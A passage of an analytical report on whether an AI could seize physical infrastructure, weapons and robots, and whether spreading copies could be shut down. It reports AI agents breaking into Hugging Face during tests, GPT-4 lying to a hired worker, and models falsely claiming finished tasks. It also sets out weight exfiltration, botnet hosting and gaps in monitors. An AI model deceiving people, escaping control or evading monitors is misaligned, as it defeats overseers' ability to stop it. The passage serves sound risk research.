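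The counts also include a lot of equipment that matters little to a takeover, such as the heating in an office block, and an exposed device may still require a password. But Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the hosts in Censys's count also run an ordinary service such as a web page or remote login, so an intruder might get in without understanding industrial equipment.

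The total number of control systems in the world is unknown, so these figures don't show what share of them is exposed. A system can also be missing from a scan without having an air gap. The companies McGurk described could have hidden every controller behind a firewall and still had 11 connections to the office network.

### Which systems are isolated, and how to check

Nuclear reactors are probably the best example of real isolation. Computertrends reports that the US regulator requires a data diode or an air gap between a reactor's safety systems and outside communications. Even the engineer who dismissed air gaps in Communications of the ACM had been told that reactor controls have them. Many classified military networks are also separate from the internet. Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, the head of the Indian Air Force, said that India's are air-gapped, and that its enemies turn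 to insiders for this reason.

An air gap offers no protection against an AI that the owner installs behind it. Vaughan would therefore forbid AI inside isolated networks, but the Pentagon is already putting it on classified networks. An AI there could act only on systems inside the gap, but on a military network those might include the most important ones.

Claims of isolation are much less reliable for waterworks, factories and power grids. After the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, CISA warned that utilities might have no record of the cellular modems the attackers were using. An operator, supplier or contractor may have installed the modem years ago, so a manager could honestly but wrongly say that the system was isolated. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure from the attacks, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater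 Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

AI is also a reason for new connections. In the SANS survey, 37 per cent of organisations were using or testing AI to run or improve industrial processes. Of the AI systems already in operation, 26 per cent could send data or commands back to the controls, most of them through the cloud. Help Net Security reports that respondents didn't know whether another 26 per cent could do this.

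An audit could establish whether an air gap keeps a particular site's system out of reach, but it would have to start with the equipment, because the network diagram shows only the connections somebody remembered to draw. At the water utility, the auditor would follow every cable out of the pump controller's cabinet, look for modems and radios, and compare what she found with the mobile phone bills, including those of contractors. She would try to send messages from the control network to the outside and from the office to the controls. She would also ask for a record of every memory stick and laptop carried across the gap in the past year, and who had checked each one.

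An audit that finds no connections makes an air gap more likely but doesn't prove it, since a single missed connection would mean there is no gap. The utility could therefore finish the audit by unplugging every link it knows about and running the pump that way for a week. If a contractor can still see the tank level from his own office, the auditor has missed a connection.

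## Whether control of computers brings control of machines and weapons

Suppose the auditor at the water utility misses a forgotten modem, and an AI uses it to reach the pump controller. The AI can now read the tank level and change the set point, which completes the second step of the premise for one system. To complete the third, it has to make the pump do something that serves its plan.

### From entering a system to moving a machine

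The AI has to understand the process well enough to know what its commands will do. If a town's water tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and the town uses 50 an hour, people will have water for 20 hours after the pump stops. The AI must keep the pump off that whole time without an operator noticing. It could send false readings to the control screen, but it would need to know what a normal day's readings look like.

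It must also get past devices that work independently of the controller, like the pump's float switch. Boilers and chemical plants have similar devices, such as valves that open when the pressure gets too high. Some safety devices are now computers themselves. In 2017, intruders got into the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but their tampering made the controllers shut the plant down, as safety devices should when they fail.

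If all that fails, the utility's staff can still go to the pump and run it by hand. To keep the pump out of service, an attacker then has to break it or find a way to interfere each time they restart it.

Stopping a machine is much easier than using it. Almost any wrong command might halt a factory, but making the factory build something useful takes thousands of correct ones, as well as deliveries of materials and somebody to clear jams. An AI that wanted to rule would need to both disable its opponents' machines and keep its own running.

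### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity at three regional power companies in Ukraine. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) calls this the first known cyberattack to cause blackouts in a country's grid. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to a joint report by the SANS training institute and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's security information centre.

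At one of the companies, the attackers disconnected 30 substations that served 80,000 customers. SANS reports that the company had restored power to all of these customers by 18:56 that evening. It worked without its control software because the software was still infected. Field staff at the affected companies went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. The computers took longer to recover than the power supply, and CISA reported in February 2016 that all three companies were still operating under constraints.

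The attackers spent much longer preparing than the companies spent restoring power, which took several hours. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary of the joint report, says they began exploring the network about six months beforehand and then hit the companies within 30 minutes of one another. An AI could probably do some of this preparation faster, given that OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to get administrator access at Hugging Face. But those were ordinary computers, and the agents didn't have to predict how a grid would respond.

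A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv, and engineers had the power back by 1:05 a.m. Both blackouts were small for a country of more than 40 million people. An AI with many copies might attack 300 companies at once instead of three, but each company's own field staff would be restoring power at the same time. If the attack only opened breakers, 300 local blackouts might not last much longer than three blackouts would.

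That reasoning fails if the whole grid goes down, because most power stations need outside power to restart. It also fails if the attack destroys equipment, as Stuxnet did. Large transformers can take a year or more to replace, and every company would be ordering them from the same few factories. The strong reading of the premise therefore depends mostly on attacks that break machinery or bring down whole grids, which are harder to carry out than local blackouts.

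### The Polish attacks of 2025

Attackers in Poland did aim to cause destruction, but they only partly succeeded. On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, they struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, they wrecked equipment that the grid operator used to control the farms remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, the attackers had spent a long time inside the network and could move around it freely, but security software blocked the program they had brought to erase the plant's data.

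They got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says the attack began at about 7 a.m. and shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant* (2026) reports that recovery started at about 7:30, while the intruders were still active in the network, and that customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The operators initially thought a contractor had made a mistake, according to The Record, and they could begin the recovery without knowing that anyone had attacked them.

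These cases are reassuring about manual operation, but they are few. SecurityWeek reports that Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, said he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country. The attackers were also presumably people with limited aims. An AI trying to disable a whole country would attack more places and have no reason to stop after one morning.

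### Nuclear weapons

Colossus and Skynet avoid these difficulties because their owners connect them directly to the missiles. Real nuclear forces rely on people at several points. Practices differ among the nine nuclear-armed states, which keep the details secret, but in general a political leader gives the order, with a code to prove it is genuine. The order travels over military communications separate from the public internet. The crew checks the code against one they already hold, and at least two people have to act together to launch. Many weapons also have coded locks. An AI that controlled every computer on the internet would still need to produce an order that the crews accepted.

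No launch command, however convincing, could immediately fire most of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Only about a third are on missiles or at bomber bases. People would have to take the others out of storage and fit them to missiles or aircraft.

The United States, Britain and France publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. These are political promises, and no inspectors check whether anyone keeps them.

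The person making the decision can also be wrong about what is happening. In 1979 someone loaded a training exercise into American warning computers, which then displayed a large Soviet attack. In 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. Neither alarm led to a launch, partly because people could compare the warning with other evidence. The Americans checked their radars and satellites, and the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, reasoning that a real attack would involve many more missiles.

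AI is more likely to enter nuclear forces through this kind of work than through the launch order. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never decide for them. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements put commercial models on classified networks, but they don't show whether any nuclear warning centre uses one. Outsiders can't tell how far any of the nine nuclear-armed states has gone in using AI for this work.

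Using AI in warning systems could make them less safe even if a human makes every decision. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, independently. Both would give false alarms on the same day only once in a million days. If one AI interprets the data from both, an error in the AI could produce two matching false alarms, and an officer who compared them would not have two independent pieces of evidence. She would also have little time to check, since a missile can fly from Russia to the United States in about half an hour.

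RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, considers three ways AI might lead to nuclear use, which The Sociable quotes in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government could deliberately put AI into the chain of decisions. AI could deceive officials with political disinformation or false technical signals. Or AI could take control without authority, if it entered the chain at some future time when safeguards were weak. The stories usually involve unauthorised control, which is the route that the codes, crews and locks obstruct most. Deception requires far less access, and the false alarms show how it might begin.

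### Robots, vehicles and drones

A car or a drone is in some ways a better target than a power station. Every car of one model can run the same software, whereas two pumping stations with the same controller may be set up differently. The car's software may also already be able to steer and brake, so an intruder would not have to learn how the machine works. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It counts driverless cars and drones as robots, as well as household and business machines.

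The manufacturer normally sends such updates to cars and most household robots. A carmaker typically signs each update with a secret digital key, and the car refuses software without a valid signature. Drone owners often have to approve an update before it installs. A factory's engineers usually control updates to its machines, although a supplier may have a maintenance connection. Armed forces control the updates to their own drones. An intruder who had a carmaker's key and access to its update servers could therefore take control of all its cars, whereas one owner's password might give control of only that owner's car.

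An accident and an experiment suggest how many machines a single error or attack could reach. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, and technicians had to repair many of them in person. That update affected computers rather than vehicles, but in 2015 two security researchers interfered with a Jeep from miles away as it drove along a motorway, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers exploited a vulnerability, so they didn't need the maker's permission to send an update.

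Even so, a robot can do only what its body allows. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner could do little harm, and a small drone has to land and recharge after perhaps half an hour. Vermeer and Bonds's team is mainly concerned that an AI able to do any intellectual task could run future robots that move easily, handle objects well and carry enough computing power to act on their own. In the team's most severe example, robots, vehicles and drones attack the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work, while driverless vehicles block the emergency services.

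They also point out that if robots take over repair work, there may not be enough trained people left to restore services after an attack. Ukraine's power companies recovered because they had field staff who knew how to close a breaker. Smith and colleagues report that in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, two of the players' three priorities were more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

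*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* warns about a possible future but does not estimate how likely it is. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. They recommend building specialised robots instead of general ones, requiring a minimum level of security, and banning some combinations of abilities. Specialised robots are less useful to their owners as well as to attackers, so manufacturers will have a commercial reason to resist the first recommendation.

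### What RAND says an AI would need to kill everyone

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon began by assuming that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for AI to wipe them out, and then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could. They concluded that it would fail unless it had all four of these:

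- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to continue without humans to maintain it

The study found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead, it could not irradiate all the usable farmland, and some people would survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the study could not rule out extinction if an AI used several pathogens and then hunted down isolated communities. According to the study, making and releasing a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could also leave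 the Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to produce that much gas in secret, and the study says it is unclear how AI would bring this about.

The study supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover. An AI that killed a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons, or only threatened to, might be able to rule the survivors. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI in control of society would have no need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or give a small group a false reason to make weapons. This is a fair objection to the study's conclusion about extinction, but it assumes the AI already has control, so it doesn't explain how the AI would gain it.

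The fourth item on the list is also a problem for a takeover, at least a violent one. According to *The Sociable*'s account of the study, once a pandemic had killed enough people, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on" would almost certainly shut down. The chips might last a while. If 5 per cent failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years. Electricity would be the more urgent problem, since power stations need fuel, repairs and operators, and a data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for only a few days. The AI would need capable robots running the grid before it attacked, or it would have to keep many people alive and working.

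No current AI appears to have all four capabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios says AI would have to get much better at, among other things, accessing real-world systems, planning for the long term and resisting shutdown.

### People instead of machines

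An AI that can't operate a machine might get a person to do it. This may be a strong objection to much of this section's argument, because a person can do things that no remote intruder can. For example, a contractor with a convincing work order could switch off the pump by hand and disconnect the float switch.

The best evidence that AI can influence strangers comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people each chatted by text with an AI or a human without being told which. On political questions, the AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Eight hours of coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

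In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about another topic, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

This is good evidence that AI can persuade people by text, but it doesn't show that AI could recruit them for sabotage. The participants were survey volunteers giving small sums they had just received to a well-known charity, and nobody asked them to break a rule or take a risk. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Many facts about a charity may give someone a good reason to donate, but it is hard to think of facts that would make an engineer disable a safety device.

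The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This fading matters a lot if the AI needs an accomplice for years, though hardly at all if it needs someone to flip a switch that afternoon.

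On the other hand, an AI that can pay people may not have to change their minds. In a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4, a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved a puzzle meant to keep robots out. The model did not hire him unaided, since a researcher operated the website for it. But the worker had no reason to think this was more than a small paid job.

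The success of such a plan depends on whether people can see what they are helping with. Suppose one stranger in 10,000 would knowingly help with sabotage, and one in 100 would report the request to somebody who could stop it. The AI's chance of finding a helper before the first report is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01), or about 1 per cent. If the job looks innocent, so that one in ten accepts it and only one in 10,000 reports it, the chance is 99.9 per cent. An AI would therefore do better to divide its plan into harmless-looking errands. That may not be possible if the plan includes a step such as disconnecting the float switch at a waterworks, which is harder to disguise than delivering a parcel.

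Experts who met in January 2026 agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026). They expected AI to help defenders find and fix software flaws, but also to worsen impersonation and other attacks on human trust. If they are right, deceiving people may become an easier way into guarded systems than exploiting software flaws. However, they met six months before the break-in at Hugging Face and might now have different expectations about software security.

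### Measuring the gap between access and effect

An experiment could test the third step separately from the second. Testers would build a training site with real pumps and breakers, give an AI agent full access to the control network from the start, and ask it to produce a specific result, such as keeping a water tank empty for 24 hours. The site would have working safety devices and trained operators who could use the hand controls. If agents regularly succeeded, access to the computers would be nearly as good as control of the machinery, at least at sites like that one. If the operators usually refilled the tank within hours, access would allow little more than a brief disruption.

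The testers could then repeat this with half the staff, since many utilities have few people to send out. They could also repeat it at several sites at once with a shared stock of spare parts. This multi-site test would matter most for the strong reading, because it would measure whether recovery slows as the attack spreads.

Nobody can run such a test on nuclear forces, but governments could let cleared inspectors trace the data behind a warning and check whether one AI handles sensors that are supposed to be independent. To test people, researchers could, with an ethics board's approval, have an AI offer strangers money for a harmless task that looks plainly suspicious, then count how many accept and how many report it.

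## Whether an AI that has spread could be shut down

An AI that has stopped a town's pump must keep it off until the tank is dry, and people may switch off the AI first. The fourth step of the premise is that they can't do this in time. Whether that is true depends mostly on where the AI is running. It could be a model in its developer's data centre, or an agent that still depends on that model but holds credentials for other people's systems. It could also have copied its weights to hardware the developer doesn't control, where the copies run independently.

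### Who can stop it, and how fast

A developer can stop a model in its own data centre by ending the programs that run it, blocking its network connection or cutting the power. Each takes seconds or minutes once somebody decides to do it. The best-known models already run in several data centres, as Vox points out, so cutting the power to one building would stop only part of the service. But the developer can send the same shutdown order to every data centre.

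Noticing the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first note on an improvised message board on 12 May. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, 68 days later, and afterwards quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. In a milder case, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour from a model in limited internal use, paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. That is how a shutdown should work, but it doesn't show what would happen with a model that resisted.

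When an agent holds credentials on other systems, more people can stop it. The developer can stop the model, the organization using the agent can shut down the software around it, and the owner of each system can cancel the agent's credentials there. Each can act without the others' permission. For example, Hugging Face expelled OpenAI's agents before it knew they were OpenAI's.

Cancelling a credential takes seconds, but an agent may have created new accounts or left programs running, and finding those can take days. Each owner can protect only their own systems. Stopping the model ends the agent's activity everywhere, but somebody first has to trace the agent to its developer. In July, that took about nine days from the start of the main attack.

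No single person or company can stop all the independent copies of an AI that has spread. A cloud company can shut down the copy on its servers, the owner of a hijacked computer can unplug it, and a government can seize machines on its own territory. These steps are quick once someone has found the copy, but the search could take months, and a copy in a country that refuses to help might stay out of reach.

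Ordinary malicious software gives some idea of what to expect. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet registries largely contained it by working together to keep its makers from sending it instructions, and it never did the damage people feared. But hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it years later.

### Four reasons unplugging might fail

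Officials at Britain's foreign ministry once asked a visiting AI researcher whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The researcher's answer became a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can't we just unplug it?* That post and Yudkowsky and Soares's shorter answer on their book's website together give four main reasons unplugging might fail: speed, concealment, dependence and copying.

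A working switch doesn't help if the harm is done before anyone can reach it. The post treats faster shutdown mechanisms as only a minor help and recommends building powerful systems cautiously instead. The best objection is that some parts of a takeover can't be hurried. The town's tank takes 20 hours to empty however fast the AI thinks. Copying the trillion-weight model out of the building takes over two hours at one gigabit a second, and more than nine days if the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed.

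Defenders can also automate their response. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from that attack, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test.

An AI could keep people from switching it off by hiding the danger it poses, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn". *Can't we just unplug it?* adds that people may leave a system on even when they know exactly how powerful it is, because they don't realise that its aims are harmful.

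However, people don't need to understand an AI's aims to notice that a terabyte of data has been sent out of the building or that a server is using unexplained electricity. An AI that stays inactive to avoid leaving such traces is harmless while it is inactive. This objection holds only if somebody checks the traces and takes them seriously, which OpenAI's staff did not always do in May and June.

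People are reluctant to shut down an AI they depend on. *If Anyone Builds It* says it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of revenue. Customers may object too, since shutting down an AI that runs payrolls or hospital records harms the people who rely on it. *Can't we just unplug it?* therefore asks who the "we" in its title is. It predicts that the first difficulties in shutting down AI will come from dependence, including people's emotional attachment to AI companions.

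Governments do shut down valuable technology when the danger is obvious. In March 2019, within days of the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, regulators grounded the aircraft almost everywhere. But it had stayed in service for more than four months after the first crash. A backup can shorten such delays by making a shutdown less disruptive. A water utility that can return to an older model, or to a clerk with a telephone, has less reason to wait for proof that its current AI is dangerous.

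According to the post, copies of the AI are the hardest problem because people rarely manage to eliminate anything that reproduces. They usually wait for it to run out of resources, as with a wildfire, or learn to live with it, as with an invasive species. Engineers also already design important services to keep running if somebody unplugs a power cable.

Responders can eliminate an AI that has spread without finding every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the AI makes them. Suppose each copy sets up a new one every ten days on average, and responders remove a fifth of all copies each day. The total then falls by 12% a day (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88), and a thousand copies would be gone in about eight weeks. If each copy instead sets up a new one every three days, the total grows by about 7% a day and doubles every 11 days. At the same rate of removal, the total stays constant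 if each copy sets up a new one every four days.

The post also suggests that an AI could defend itself with weapons, propaganda or legal protection. An AI that controlled weapons would be harder to switch off, but this assumes it has already completed the third step of the premise.

### Whether an AI can live on any device

How fast an AI could copy itself depends on how many machines can run it. In the most frightening version of the story, every phone and laptop can run it.

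The trillion-weight model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of accelerator, the specialised chip that runs large models in data centres, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so at least 13 are needed to hold the model's weights (1,000 / 80 = 12.5). Holding them on home computers with eight gigabytes of memory each would take 125 machines, with no room left for their other software or for the text the model is processing.

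Those 125 computers would also have to work together over the internet. If each one held a consecutive slice of the model, every token would have to pass through all 125 in turn. At a fiftieth of a second per hop, the model would produce one token every 2.5 seconds, and a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 42 minutes. The computers could work on many tasks at once, but that wouldn't make any single task faster.

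Home computers also get switched off. If each of the 125 computers holding a slice of the model is available 99 per cent of the time, all of them are available together only 28 per cent of the time. Storing each slice on two computers would raise that figure to about 99 per cent. A botnet of a million home computers could then hold 4,000 very slow copies of the model. So an AI might well survive on stolen home computers, but it would have trouble outpacing anyone.

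Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI might work out how to run much smaller copies. Engineers already shrink models by storing each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight usually reduces quality only slightly, and would let the model run on seven accelerators or 63 home computers. To fit on one home computer, however, the model would have to shrink 125-fold from its original size. Shrinking it that much with current methods would make it much weaker, perhaps too weak to carry out the plan or hide from the people looking for it.

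This reply gets stronger over time, because new small models tend to match what large ones could do a few years earlier. If some fixed level of ability is enough to overpower people, home computers may eventually be able to run a model that has it. But if the AI has to stay ahead of defenders who use the largest models available, a small copy will always be at a disadvantage.

Stolen or rented data-centre capacity would suit the AI better. Servers often hold eight accelerators, so two servers could run the whole model at full speed, and some newer chips have so much memory that one server would be enough. If an accelerator rents for $2 an hour, 16 cost about $280,000 a year, and human fraudsters have often stolen that much. The same two servers could run dozens of agents at once, because the agents can share one copy of the weights.

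An AI therefore can't run on just any device, but it could run in any of a great many data centres. Two servers are easier to overlook than 250 hijacked computers, but also easier to stop, because one company owns them and can turn them off.

A company that could shut the AI down might not want to. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could ask for refuge in the data centre of a rogue state. If that government wanted the AI's help, outsiders would have to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack the data centre, and none of these is quick. But the AI would still depend on people who could switch it off, and the government might watch it more closely than its developer had.

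Hardware also affects who is likely to release a self-copying AI. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately release an AI worm from an AI that spreads on its own. It points out that a rogue frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, faces extra barriers because it has to steal or recreate its own weights and may need specialised equipment. People who release a worm can choose a small model that anyone can download.

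### Tests of self-replication

The AI Security Institute has tested whether models have the skills to copy themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 tests of abilities such as obtaining weights, paying for computing power and keeping control of it. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

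The same report says models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks were simplified, and models did best on the early stages, such as getting money and computing power. They were much worse at setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running. Outside the tests, an AI would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

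The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, an earlier account of the full set of 20 tests, also cautions that a model that passes all of them may still be unable to copy itself across the internet, though one that fails some of them probably can't. The best model at that time scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 when it had ten tries at each task. If the tries are independent and equally hard, a model can reach a 50 per cent score with only a 7 per cent chance of success on each try. One success in ten tries might be enough, unless a failed try gets the AI caught.

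The tests may also have understated what models could do. Some models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, and others did nothing but reported that they had finished. The results are also from 2025, before the models that broke into Hugging Face, so they are poor evidence of what the best models could do by late 2026, though they are good evidence of rapid improvement.

### Extreme measures against a worldwide spread

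If copies of an AI spread around the world, people might consider desperate responses. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and programs that hunt the AI. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and he wanted to check whether they were. He considered only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

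The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics below. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

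Even then, the pulse might not disable the computers running the AI. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Power lines are more vulnerable, so the pulse might stop the AI by cutting off its electricity, but hospitals and waterworks would lose theirs too. Other nuclear states could mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be workable.

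An internet shutdown would aim to keep copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. One way to do this would be to have the large networks that carry most long-distance traffic stop sending other networks the routing information needed to reach them. Most of these large networks are probably based outside the United States, so the US government would need control of many foreign companies at once.

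Another way would be to shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

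Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical equipment. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The rest could still travel by other routes, including satellites and private cables. The disruption would be a serious problem for an AI spread over 125 home computers, which needs constant communication to produce a single word, but would affect a copy on two neighbouring servers much less.

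Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only isolate the copies of the AI. People would still have to find and remove them, and organise the search without the internet.

The last option is to fight the AI with other programs. Some would spread through the same computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and others would find its copies and delete them. These programs would have one advantage, because their makers could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. But a program restricted enough to be safe might lose to an AI without restrictions, and an unrestricted program might become a second rogue AI. Vermeer considers this option more promising than the other two, although it is highly speculative.

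He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against an AI that had spread worldwide. He also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate beforehand, because that would allow local and national responses that are impossible to arrange during a crisis, and that prevention is extremely important because there may be no cure.

These conclusions support the takeover stories less than they appear to. Vermeer assumes that the AI is spread around the world or soon will be, and that it may be able to survive without people to maintain it. He also leaves out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, though he says these would probably be better wherever responders can identify the targets. A very large model needs data-centre hardware to work at full speed, so many of its copies would be in places where local measures apply. The study therefore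 shows that there is no good worldwide measure for shutting down the AI, but it leaves open whether thousands of local measures would be enough.

### The switches that existed by late 2026

Developers' safeguards are mostly meant to stop an AI before it spreads. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several layers of defence and says there is no red button for shutting an AI down.

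At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads other models' written reasoning and looks for dangerous plans. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitor should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune adds that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their aims.

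An hour is much better than 68 days. If an AI started copying itself when the monitor noticed it, it could send 450 gigabytes in that hour at one gigabit a second, less than half of the trillion-weight model. At ten gigabits a second, it could send the whole file in 13 minutes, so the rule is much more useful if the developer also limits outgoing traffic. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic. It told two members of Congress in September that it was working on this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), but it did not give them the logs from July.

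Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. Axios reports that in a test with 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and reliably caught only eight. A monitor with an even chance of catching any attack on each trial would miss a given attack all ten times only about once in 1,000. The repeated misses therefore suggest that the monitoring can't detect certain kinds of attack, and that running it again would not help. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

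The software company MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an AI agent needs. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Presumably the product can block only the credentials it manages, so a password the agent found elsewhere would still work.

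In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, proposed the closest thing to an off switch for independent copies of an AI: advanced AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If licences lasted 30 days, chips that an AI had stolen would stop working within a month, even if nobody had found them. The group says that existing versions of this technology would need much better protection against tampering, and that countries with such chips would have to coordinate. Licensing would not affect home computers or chips already sold without the mechanism.

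Another question is who may order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced in July, would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. No American law guarantees this now, according to a supporter quoted by Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. Under the bill, the homeland security secretary could order a company to shut a system down after a serious incident, and inspectors would check that it had complied. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in early September. In the European Union, the Commission has had the power since 2 August to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, The Next Web reports.

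These powers work only if there is a company to give the order to, so they are of little use against independent copies. The American bill also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test. A lawyer could argue that it was no longer a structured test once the agents got out, but the bill leaves this unclear.

### A drill that could settle the dispute

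People who disagree about whether unplugging would work could agree on a series of drills to test it. To test a developer, an outside inspector would arrive without warning and ask it to stop every running copy of one model, including copies that researchers use. The inspector would time the shutdown by measuring power and network traffic rather than relying on the developer's list, which would omit any copy the developer had forgotten.

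Several companies could test their response to an agent that has spread. Each would give a harmless agent a number of accounts and let testers create more for it without telling the security staff. After the alarm was raised, the staff would try to cancel all the agent's accounts. The important result would be how many still worked an hour later and a day later.

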